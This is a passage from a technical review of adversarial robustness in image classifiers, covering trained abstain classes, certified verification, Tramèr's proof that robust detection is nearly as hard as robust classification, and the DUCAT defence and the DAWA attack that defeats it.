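min over the region of max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

and it must hold for every k.

Suppose a hidden value h can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the scores are 4h for the true label, 4 − 4h for abstain and 1 for a wrong label. The true and abstain scores can each fall to 0, so neither is always above the wrong label's score. But their average is always 2, so at least one of them is always 2 or more, and the wrong label never has the highest score. The condition holds if any weighted average of the two scores exceeds the wrong label's score across the whole region, so the verifier searches for weights that achieve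 this.

### Training towards the true label or an abstain label

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, set out the training loss of the 2021 method before extending it:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_clean

L_robust is the largest loss on the true label that any change within the limit can cause. L_clean is the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. L_abstain is also a worst case over the allowed changes, but the loss for each altered input is the smaller of the loss for the true label and the loss for abstain. If an altered photograph gets probabilities of 0.1 for its true label and 0.7 for abstain, those losses are 2.30 and 0.36, so the loss used is 0.36. If a wrong label gets 0.8 and the true label and abstain get 0.1 each, the loss used is 2.30.

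Nobody can calculate these worst cases exactly for a large network, so training minimises upper bounds on them computed with IBP. This makes the network safer and easier to verify, because it learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

This loss lets the network keep the true label for an altered input where it can and abstain otherwise, whereas the hard and graded null labels of 2017 fixed the answer in advance. The network therefore never has to reject an image that is almost identical to a clean one. But a network could satisfy L_abstain alone by abstaining on everything, so the other two terms are needed to make it classify.

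### Several abstain classes

Baharlouei and colleagues gave the network several abstain outputs, any of which means "reject". They illustrate the benefit with inputs that are single numbers. A third are real and cluster around 0, and the rest are adversarial and cluster around −10 and +10. A linear classifier with one abstain class can split the number line at only one point. If it rejects everything above 5, it accepts the adversarial cluster at −10, and its error rate is about 34%, no better than rejecting every input.

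With two abstain classes, the scores can be 5 for "real", x for one abstain class and −x for the other. "Real" then has the highest score only when x is between −5 and 5, and the error rate falls below 1%.

A network with one more layer could merge several abstain scores into one and make the same decisions, but the extra layer would loosen the interval bounds. In a small demonstration on 400 points, IBP failed to verify 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain classes and 21 for an equivalent three-layer network with one.

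Extra abstain classes don't help if they all learn the same thing. In the example with numbers, suppose both abstain scores start as x. Both classes reject inputs above 5, and neither covers the cluster at −10. Adjusting either score slightly doesn't reduce the error, because the score would have to reverse direction before it rejected anything new. Training therefore gets stuck with two copies of one class, which the researchers call model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, small networks improved as the number of abstain classes rose from one to four, then got worse, and they did worse with ten than with one.

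The remedy uses the weights from the verifier's averages. For each abstain class, training computes its average weight over a batch of images and adds a penalty if this falls below a threshold:

penalty = μ · Σ max(0, threshold − average weight)²

With a threshold of 0.05, an abstain class with an average weight of 0.01 adds 0.0016μ to the penalty, and one with an average weight of 0.08 adds nothing. The proofs then have to give every abstain class some weight, so training favours networks in which each one is useful. With this penalty, performance hardly varied between four and twenty abstain classes, and Baharlouei and colleagues suggest using as many as there are ordinary labels.

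### Results on photographs and digits

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and 16/255. Standard error is the share of clean photographs that don't get their true label, including those the network rejects. Verified error is the share for which the verifier can't rule out a wrong label. IBP-CROWN adds tighter bounds to IBP.

| Classifier | Standard error, 8/255 | Verified error, 8/255 | Standard error, 16/255 | Verified error, 16/255 |
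|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no rejection | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| IBP-CROWN, no rejection | 54.02% | 66.94% | 66.06% | 76.80% |
| One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several abstain classes | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |

At 8/255, one abstain class lowers the verified error by 4.8 points compared with plain IBP but raises the standard error by 5.1. The gain is clearer at 16/255, where the verified error falls by 10.2 points and the standard error falls too. Other classifiers without rejection do about as well as those in the table at 8/255. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96% with IBP in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). Fan and Li combined IBP with adversarial training and reached 66.57%.

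Using several abstain classes instead of one lowers the verified error by another 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. Baharlouei and colleagues claim a gain of more than 5% on CIFAR-10, but this seems to depend on Beta-CROWN, a tighter and slower verifier that lowers the verified error of the same two networks to 57.55% and 62.81%. The networks haven't changed, so this drop comes from photographs that were already safe but that IBP had failed to prove safe. A fair comparison would also run Beta-CROWN on the deep network with one abstain class.

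At 16/255, the network with several abstain classes has a lower verified error (62.81%) than standard error (66.25%), because abstaining on a clean photograph counts only as a standard error. A wrong label on a clean photograph counts as both, since making no change is also within the perturbation limit. So at most 62.81% of the clean photographs get a wrong label, and the network must reject at least 3.44% of them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), by Tramèr, uses a stricter score that also requires the true label on the clean input. Under that score, the error would be at least 66.25%.

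All these guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. The networks in the last two rows correctly label fewer than 45% of clean photographs, compared with 81.0% for Hosseini's 2019 redesign. Certification also becomes harder with larger images and more labels. When Gowal and colleagues certified a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the verified error was 93.87%, even with a perturbation limit of only 1/255.

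On MNIST, the certified classifiers without rejection do much better. With perturbations limited to 0.3, the verified error was 8.05% for Gowal and colleagues and 6.60% for Fan and Li. For deep networks with abstain classes, Baharlouei and colleagues report the success rate of a PGD attack at a limit of 0.4, which does not bound the error for every perturbation within that limit.

| Classifier, MNIST | Standard error | PGD success, 0.4 |
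|---|---|---|
| IBP, no rejection | 2.27% | 6.68% |
| One abstain class | 4.74% | 4.15% |
| Several abstain classes | 4.97% | 3.91% |

Adding one abstain class raises clean error by about 2.5 percentage points and lowers attack success by about the same amount, so a defender who expects few attacks would be better off without it. Using several abstain classes instead of one changes either measure by about 24 digits in 10,000.

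### Null scores computed from a bound

A null output doesn't have to be learned. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, calculated its score from how quickly the network's other scores can change. If the network's choice is label j, the null score is

z_null = max over i ≠ j of ( z_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε )

K_i is a Lipschitz bound, the most the score for label i can change when the input moves an L2 distance of 1. The formula covers the worst case, in which the chosen label's score falls and a competitor's rises, both as fast as possible. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 2, and both bounds are 1. For ε = 1, the null score is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the classifier outputs "cat". For ε = 2, the null score is 6, and the classifier outputs null.

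The classifier accepts an input only if no change of up to ε would alter the underlying network's label. It can check this when it receives the input, without knowing the true label. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, contrasts the resulting margin between labels with the infinitely thin boundary of an ordinary network.

Null is never the correct label during training, so every null output counts as a mistake. This pushes the network to make its scores change more slowly so that it can accept more inputs. Grosse and colleagues did the opposite and trained their null class on adversarial examples. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues certified correct labels for 63% of digits at an L2 distance of 1.58. Carlini and Wagner's attack on Grosse and colleagues' null class needed an average distance of 2.26.

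The guarantee also depends on the software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations of this method. Many of these implementations estimate the Lipschitz bound by power iteration, which approaches the right value but may stop before reaching it. If the estimate is too low, the null score is also too low, and the classifier accepts inputs that it should reject. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and proved that its code is correct using Dafny, a program-checking language.

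Another kind of certified classifier, the smoothed classifier, labels many noisy copies of an input and abstains if no label is common enough. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports these abstentions when measuring how large a change the classifier can withstand, because hiding them would overstate the guarantee. But when testing attacks that extract private information, it makes the classifier always give a label, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained.

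These recent papers compute the abstention from a bound or a vote. Nobody appears to have extended the trained abstain classes of 2021 and 2023 to newer networks.

### Which inputs a classifier should reject

The certificates for abstain classes count every rejection of an altered input as harmless. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) instead assigned a fixed loss of c to each rejection and 1 to each wrong label, and trained the classifier to minimise the worst-case loss under attack. With two labels, c must be below ½, because random guessing has an average loss of ½ and the classifier would otherwise never gain by rejecting. At c = 0, it could reject every input with no loss. If a classifier under attack rejects 30% of inputs and mislabels 10%, its average loss at c = 0.2 is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.16.

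Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that a classifier should reject inputs it would mislabel, whether or not anyone has altered them. The best adversarially trained models label more than half of adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and rejecting every altered input would discard those correct answers.

The ideal guide would be the true confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Among inputs on which the classifier's highest probability is above ½, the true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. It is above ½ when the answer is right, because it is then the highest probability, and below ½ when the answer is wrong, because less than ½ is left for the true label.

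Pang and colleagues measured how much this could help an adversarially trained network under a PGD attack. Without rejection, its accuracy was 53.58%. They then set thresholds to reject at most 5% of the correctly labelled photographs. Among the images the network still accepted, accuracy was 57.23% with a threshold on ordinary confidence and 88.75% with one on the true confidence.

But calculating the true confidence requires the true label, so Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate the true confidence. This network outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and multiplying the ordinary confidence by A gives the rectified confidence. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.8 and the true label 0.1. The ideal A is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If A is off by at most 0.25, the rectified confidence is at most 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. If the label with confidence 0.8 were correct,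 the ideal A would be 1 and the rectified confidence would be at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so a threshold of ½ still separates the two cases.

They prove that this works in general if A is accurate enough and the ordinary confidence is high enough. If A's error can be as large as 0.25, the ordinary confidence must exceed 2/3. Nothing guarantees that A is accurate on an input an attacker has chosen to mislead it, so the result is not a certificate.

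Pang and colleagues' rule would give a null class credit for rejecting clean images that the classifier would otherwise have mislabelled, which probably made up more than half of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs that the dustbin class rejected. A null class would also lose credit for rejecting adversarial examples that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

Chen and colleagues still judge a rejection by the size of the change to the input. Their total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause within the limit, where a wrong label counts as 1 and a rejection counts for less as the change grows. Besides the sloping penalty described earlier, they use a step penalty, which is 1 for rejecting changes up to a chosen size and 0 for rejecting larger ones.

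The table gives the loss under strong adaptive attacks, with perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the "clean only" columns, rejecting a perturbed image adds no loss. In the "up to 10%" columns, rejecting an image adds a loss of 1 if the perturbation is no more than a tenth of the limit.

| Classifier | MNIST, clean only | MNIST, up to 10% | CIFAR-10, clean only | CIFAR-10, up to 10% |
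|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 8.4% | 8.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 16.8% | 100% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Abstain class of Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 13.5% | 13.5% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Consistency check | 3.9% | 4.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

The score of confidence-calibrated training gets much worse once small changes matter. The abstain class has the same loss in both columns and under the sloping penalties. If it were stopping many attacks by rejecting them, some of those rejections should have raised its loss under a sloping penalty. The attacks seem to have rarely triggered a rejection unless they could also get a wrong label, which would mean the class was doing very little. When Chen and colleagues raised the MNIST limit to 0.4, beyond the changes used in training, the class's loss was 100%.

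The consistency check is Chen and colleagues' own defence. For each input, it runs a short PGD search nearby and rejects the input if the search finds a different label. This creates a rejected band of fixed width along the boundary. Suppose the attacker can move an input by ε, every clean input is at least ¾ε from the boundary, and the band extends ¼ε on each side. A change of less than ½ε can't reach the band, so the input keeps its true label. A change of ε can push the input at most ¼ε past the boundary, where the classifier rejects it instead of giving it a wrong label.

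On MNIST at 0.4, the check kept the loss to 9.6% when only rejections of clean inputs were penalized. But each input needs 10 to 20 extra search steps, and the search can miss a nearby label that a proof would have to rule out. Under one sloping penalty on MNIST, the check's loss was 13.3%, against 9.7% for a confidence threshold, because it rejects many large changes and those rejections are still penalized.

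For a certified abstain class, a step penalty would require two proofs for each image. The first would show that the classifier gives the true label, without abstaining, for every change up to the smaller limit. The second, which is already in use, would show that it gives the true label or abstains for every change up to the full limit. IBP can already do both calculations, but the verified errors on CIFAR-10 include only the second.

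## A proof that robust rejection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Even the best certified network with abstain classes left more than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs unverified at 8/255. Better proof methods may lower that figure, but rejection itself is also hard. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr proved that anyone who can reliably reject adversarial examples within some distance can also classify them correctly within half that distance, given enough computing time. Nobody yet knows how to classify adversarial photographs reliably, so a claim to reject nearly all of them needs strong evidence.

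### Risk with and without rejection

Tramèr calls any classifier that can reject an input a detector, so a classifier with a null class is one. The theorem uses three error rates:

- **Risk** is the share of clean inputs that don't get their true label. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error.
- **Robust risk** at distance ε is for classifiers that can't reject. It is the share of clean inputs for which at least one input within ε gets a wrong label.
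- **Robust risk with detection** at distance ε is the share of clean inputs that either don't get their true label, or have at least one input within ε whose label is neither the true one nor null.

Suppose a detector labels 95 of 100 clean photographs correctly, and for 20 of those 95 some change within ε produces a wrong label. Its risk is 5% and its robust risk with detection is 25%. A photograph counts toward the robust risk if even one change within ε produces a wrong label, whether or not any attack has found that change.

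### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem starts from a detector with risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. From it, one can build a classifier without a null class that has a risk of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The distance can be L0, L2, L-infinity or any other metric. The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

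1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives an ordinary label, return that label.
2. If it answers null, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Let x be a clean input with true label y on which the detector is robust, meaning that it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either y or null. The attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label x̂ as y.

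If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead. By the triangle inequality, going straight from x to x′ is never longer than going through x̂:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be y. The classifier can therefore make errors only near clean inputs on which the detector was not robust.

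Suppose inputs are single numbers, and a detector labels inputs below 3 as A, inputs above 7 as B, and the rest as null. A clean input at 2 belongs to A. With ε = 4, an attacker can move it anywhere from −2 to 6, where the detector outputs A or null. The new classifier only has to be robust to moves of up to 2. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 2 to 6. The only accepted inputs in that range are between 2 and 3, so the classifier outputs A. The guarantee doesn't cover a move to 5.5, which is a distance of 3.5. The classifier would then search from 3.5 to 7.5, where the only accepted inputs have label B, so it would output B.

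Now suppose the detector wrongly answers B between 5.5 and 5.6. When the classifier searches from 4, it may land in that interval and return the wrong label. But the attacker could also have misled the detector by moving the clean input directly from 2 to 5.5, so the detector was not robust on this input.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. Suppose a sender uses the codewords 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither codeword. The receiver can correct the error only if one digit was flipped, by choosing the closer codeword, so 110 becomes 111. In Tramèr's construction, clean inputs correspond to the codewords.

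Step 2 makes the classifier too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4/255 in either direction, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Following gradients may find an accepted image quickly, but it is not guaranteed to.

However, the construction needs no extra training data, which Tramèr emphasizes. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training photographs, so robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. If so, a slow classifier far more robust than any known one would be nearly as surprising as an equally robust fast one.

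Some limits proved for classifiers also carry over to detectors. For certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust risk at some distance ε, however long it computes. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### The reverse construction and its cost in clean accuracy

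Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with label k. Then the classifier gives k to everything within ε/2 of the altered input. That includes the midpoint between the altered input and x, which is also within ε/2 of x, so if k is wrong, the classifier was not robust on x.

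Unlike the first construction, this one doesn't preserve clean accuracy. The new detector accepts a clean input only if the classifier gives the same label to all nearby inputs, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench labels 93.68% of clean photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it would be robust at 16/255 on at most 73.71% of photographs. It would also reject at least 19.97% of clean photographs even though the classifier labels them correctly.

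Chen and colleagues generalised the converse, for two labels, to detectors that must not reject small changes. If the detector has to give the true label for changes of up to a fraction α of ε, and may reject larger ones, the best width for the rejected band requires a classifier that is robust at

ε′ = (1 + α) · ε / 2

With α = 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. With α = 0.1, it is 0.55ε. With α = 0.5, it is 0.75ε, so rejection extends the distance by a factor of only 1.33, compared with 2 when α = 0. They also proved that for some data no detector can do better.

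### Checking 14 published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors. Many of their developers reported only separate error rates, so Tramèr added these up to get a cautious bound:

robust risk with detection ≤ false rejection rate + share of attacks missed + risk of the underlying classifier

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 4.0. These add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a slow classifier would be at least 56% accurate at a distance of 2.0, where the best classifier known reached 10%.

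For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best one known at the time. These include the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues and detectors by teams led by Raghuram, Miller, Lee and Li. The other two, by teams led by Roth and Jha, passed the check.

| Detector | Data and distance | ε | Claimed accuracy at ε, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST, L-infinity | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
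| Raghuram | MNIST, L2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, L-infinity | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The second row can't be right, because an attacker allowed an L2 distance of 8.9 could often replace one real digit with another. That distance is larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with another label. The outlier class exceeds the best classifier by only four points, so the theorem alone would have given only mild reason for suspicion, yet Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated this defence completely. Passing the check, or failing it narrowly, is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

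Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. This reading is fair if a paper presents its detector as robust in general, but it can attribute a stronger claim to the developers than they intended.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used the theorem to check their own results. Their defence retrains a network on the incoming test images and rejects inputs close to a boundary, as Chen and colleagues' consistency check does. It reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, below the 79% that the best known classifier reached at 4/255. A later classifier could exceed 79%, so that figure is not the theoretical upper bound they call it.

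Their results for rejection without retraining are harder to interpret, because two of their comparisons give different figures, 63.4% and 45.8%, under what appears to be the same attack. Ordinary adversarial training gave 44.8%, so if the lower figure is right, rejection added only one percentage point.

### Certified detectors and current records

A weak attack can't inflate certified results, and these came close to the theorem's prediction. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, which the theorem says implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The abstain class of Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255 without the slow search. For detection at 16/255, the theorem predicted 33% and the result was 32%.

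The agreement is striking, but Tramèr acknowledges that the theorem means less here. Unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification, since one could check every image within ε. Baharlouei and colleagues later used several abstain classes to reach a verified accuracy of about 42% at 8/255, slightly above the prediction. This does not contradict the theorem, because a better certified classifier at 4/255 would raise the prediction too.

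Records for uncertified classifiers have also risen since the audit. The 73.71% at 8/255 belongs to a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for a modified version called MeanSparse, but RobustBench lists a stronger attack that lowers this to 73.10%.

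The detectors of Lee and Li still imply more than this. Lee's implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, and Li's implies one with 80% at 13/255. Both distances are larger than 8/255, and allowing larger changes can only lower a classifier's accuracy. The claims looked implausible in 2022 and are not much more plausible now, despite far larger training runs.

In the 2024 study, human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was only about 90%, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. A classifier with robust accuracy well above 90% at 8/255 would therefore have to give many images labels that people disagree with. By the theorem, so would a detector with that robust accuracy at 16/255.

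### Worst-case claims and transfer-only claims

The theorem assumes that the detector handles every input within ε. Hosseini and colleagues claimed less for null labelling in 2017, namely that it stops adversarial examples built on a surrogate. Let T be a set of attacks that build their examples without the target's parameters and stay within ε. The two claims then concern different quantities:

worst-case risk = average over clean inputs of ( largest error any change within ε can cause )

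transfer risk = largest value, over the attacks in T, of ( average error on the examples that attack builds )

The error for an input is 1 if the detector mislabels or rejects the clean version, or gives the altered version a wrong ordinary label. Otherwise it is 0. The transfer risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, but it can be much lower.

For the weaker claim, the proof fails at the step that uses the triangle inequality. The accepted input x′ is still within ε of x, but there may be no attack in T that produces it, so a low transfer risk does not guarantee that its label is correct. In the example with numbers, suppose every transferred attack moves the input from 2 to somewhere between 4 and 5, and none reaches the pocket at 5.5. The detector rejects all of these attacks, but the classifier built from it can still choose an input in the pocket and answer B.

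Restricting the search to inputs that a transferred attack might produce doesn't fix the proof. The classifier receives only x̂, not the clean input the attacker started from, so it can't determine which inputs the detector's record covers. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a null class can block ordinary transfer.

The 2017 results on digits make sense only as a claim about transferred adversarial examples. No adversarial example got past the null class, even with about 157 of the 784 pixels altered. If that held for every possible choice of 157 pixels, there would be a slow classifier that almost always classified digits correctly after an attacker changed any 78 pixels. Changing 78 pixels is probably enough to turn some digits into others.

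A defence can resist transferred attacks and still fail completely against white-box attacks. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on adversarial examples transferred from four public models, keeping the true labels. On CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled 96.1% of clean photographs and 88.6% under the most damaging of 264 transfer attacks, each pairing one of 24 public models with one of 11 methods. A white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

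### How adaptive attackers narrow the gap

A transfer-only claim depends on which attacks are in T. Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker uses public models and can't train their own. They acknowledged that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past the defence. Their defence also depended on training with the right mix of public models. Leaving out the one trained to resist L2 attacks lowered the defence's accuracy under attack by 28.5%, and leaving out the one trained to resist image corruption lowered it by 31.7%.

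Each attack added to T can raise the transfer risk but never lower it. An adaptive attacker adds attacks built on defended surrogates. The better a surrogate copies the target, the more of the target's pockets the attacker can find without seeing the target's parameters.

Carlini and Wagner attacked the outlier class with a defended surrogate, which closed nearly the whole gap. Hosseini's 2019 redesign left a gap of about 42 percentage points on CIFAR-10. That gap is consistent with the theorem but could shrink as transfer attacks improve.

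Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, asked when separate weaknesses in many models add up to one attack that works on all of them. For every classification task that is easy enough to learn, they prove that at least one of two things exists:

- an attack with computing budget S that misleads every defender whose budget is well below √S
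- a defence with budget S that withstands every attacker whose budget is well below √S, even though the defender publishes the model

A successful attack must also leave the defender's rejection rate about the same as on natural inputs, so adding a null class does not avoid the result. If no publishable defence exists for a task, hiding the parameters won't protect a small defender from a sufficiently large attacker. But the proof doesn't establish which case applies to photographs, and it does not cover an attacker and defender with similar budgets. The attacker may also submit any input, not just a slightly altered one, so the result does not fill the gap in Tramèr's proof.

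### How much a factor of two is worth

The slow search is the more theoretical of the two main objections. Tramèr's argument relies on the assumption that more computing power does little to help build robust classifiers, which the 2024 scaling study partly contradicts. More computing power raised the CIFAR-10 record by about three points, although the study estimates that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data. The extra computing power was used for training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it to search around each input.

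Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification even when the attacker and the defender both have limited computing power. Their definitions differ from Tramèr's, so their result does not make the search faster. The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where a question can have many right answers.

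The factor of two matters more in practice. The classifiers Tramèr used for comparison on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, and RobustBench lists about 64% for the same family at 8/255. A detector that matched the theorem's prediction would therefore be robust on about 79% of photographs at 8/255, which would cut the error rate from about 36% to 21%. Classifiers without rejection have since improved by less than that at 8/255.

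But a detector built by the reverse construction would also have a clean accuracy of only 79%, compared with about 88.5% for the classifier. It would gain 15 points on attacked photographs and lose 9.5 on clean ones. If a false rejection is as bad as a wrong label, the detector is the better choice only when more than about 39% of all photographs are adversarial.

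## Defences that keep the true label instead of rejecting

Robust rejection is nearly as hard as robust classification, so a defender may lose little by aiming for the true label, and a correct answer spares the user a rejection. Three recent defences aim for the true label. One adds extra outputs that map to the ordinary labels, another trains on attacks transferred from public models, and the third scrambles the input with a secret key to protect Gmail's malware scanning.

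### A twin output for every label

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an altered image the same label as the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that this requirement is too strict. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four versions of adversarial training and attacked each with ten steps of PGD. On more than 80% of the test photographs, either all four networks resisted or all four failed, and up to 40% of the adversarial examples always succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the training target rather than to any one method. But the networks also shared a design and training images, which could explain some of the common failures.

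Their method, DUCAT, doubles the network's last layer. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the network gets twenty outputs, and output k + 10 is the twin of label k. (The paper calls the twins dummy classes.) Each training target is split between a label and its twin:

| Training image | True label | Its twin | All other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | β₁ | 1 − β₁ | 0 |
| Adversarial | 1 − β₂ | β₂ | 0 |

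In the main experiments, β₁ was 0.75 and β₂ was 1, so a clean cat image has a target of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for its twin, while an adversarial cat image has a target of 1 for the twin. Training gives the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. At test time, the system subtracts 10 from any output above 10, so 14 becomes 4 and the user sees only the original labels.

The 0.25 weight on clean images links each twin to its label. When Wang and colleagues removed this link by putting all the weight for clean images on the true label, the network did very well against the ten-step PGD it had trained on but collapsed under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks. The outlier class trained on FGSM had failed similarly, by learning to recognise one attack. DUCAT is also sensitive to timing. It takes over from ordinary adversarial training at epoch 105 of 130, and starting at epoch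 100 produced a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack.

With the chosen settings, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.92% with standard adversarial training to 88.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%. Defences rarely improve both at once. The twins helped much less with TRADES, another version of adversarial training, where clean accuracy fell by about two points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by half a point.

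### An attack that avoids both outputs

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's parameters but not how the system maps twins back to labels. They point out that the mapping is not part of the network and that a defender could shuffle the pairs. This secrecy seems weak, because training gives a clean image's twin about a quarter of the probability. An attacker with the parameters could probably find each pair by checking which output comes second on a few clean images.

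AutoAttack tries to make any other output score higher than the true label. The twin's score is the easiest to raise, so many examples are classified as the twin, and the system converts them back into correct answers. Wang and colleagues also tested PGD aimed at a randomly chosen label, and accuracy was 70.23%, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD. But a random label is often a difficult target, and an attacker would choose an easier one.

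Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote the mapping into the attack. Their attack succeeds only when some other output beats both the true label and its twin. At each step it increases

w · (loss on the true label) + (1 − w) · (loss on its twin)

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · (z_true − z_twin)))

The weight w puts more emphasis on whichever of the two scores is higher. With c = 2, a true score of 3 and a twin score of 4, w is about 0.12, so 88% of the weight falls on the twin. As the twin's score drops, the weight moves back to the true label. Shifting the weight smoothly worked better than switching it abruptly.

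On the standard CIFAR-10 version of DUCAT, DAWA reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. The table shows accuracy with pixel changes of up to 8/255, and its DAWA column is for the 1,000-step attack. MART and Cons-AT are two more versions of adversarial training.

| Data and training | Clean, no twins | Clean, twins | AutoAttack, no twins | AutoAttack, twins | DAWA, twins |
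|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 56.56% | 70.71% | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83% | 56.73% | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 58.53% | 72.29% | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

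In every row, the network with twins does worse under DAWA than the network without them does under AutoAttack. The attacks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but AutoAttack is a fair test of a network that has no twins to catch the adversarial examples. The twins therefore seem to raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness. They could still be useful where attacks are rare. On CIFAR-10 with standard training, the twins raise accuracy by 5.89 points on clean photographs and lower it by 17.22 on attacked ones, so they improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 25% of photographs are adversarial.

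The first evaluation made an old mistake. Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss from 2016, unmodified, would have pushed examples away from the twins, just as it pushes them away from a null class.

### What the extra outputs are for

A twin class keeps the predicted label that a null class would discard, which makes some mistakes harmless. If the classifier assigns a clean image of a cat to the cat's twin class, the user still gets "cat", whereas assigning it to the null class is a false rejection. Baharlouei and colleagues also suggested adding as many extra outputs as there are labels, but all of their extra outputs mean "reject".

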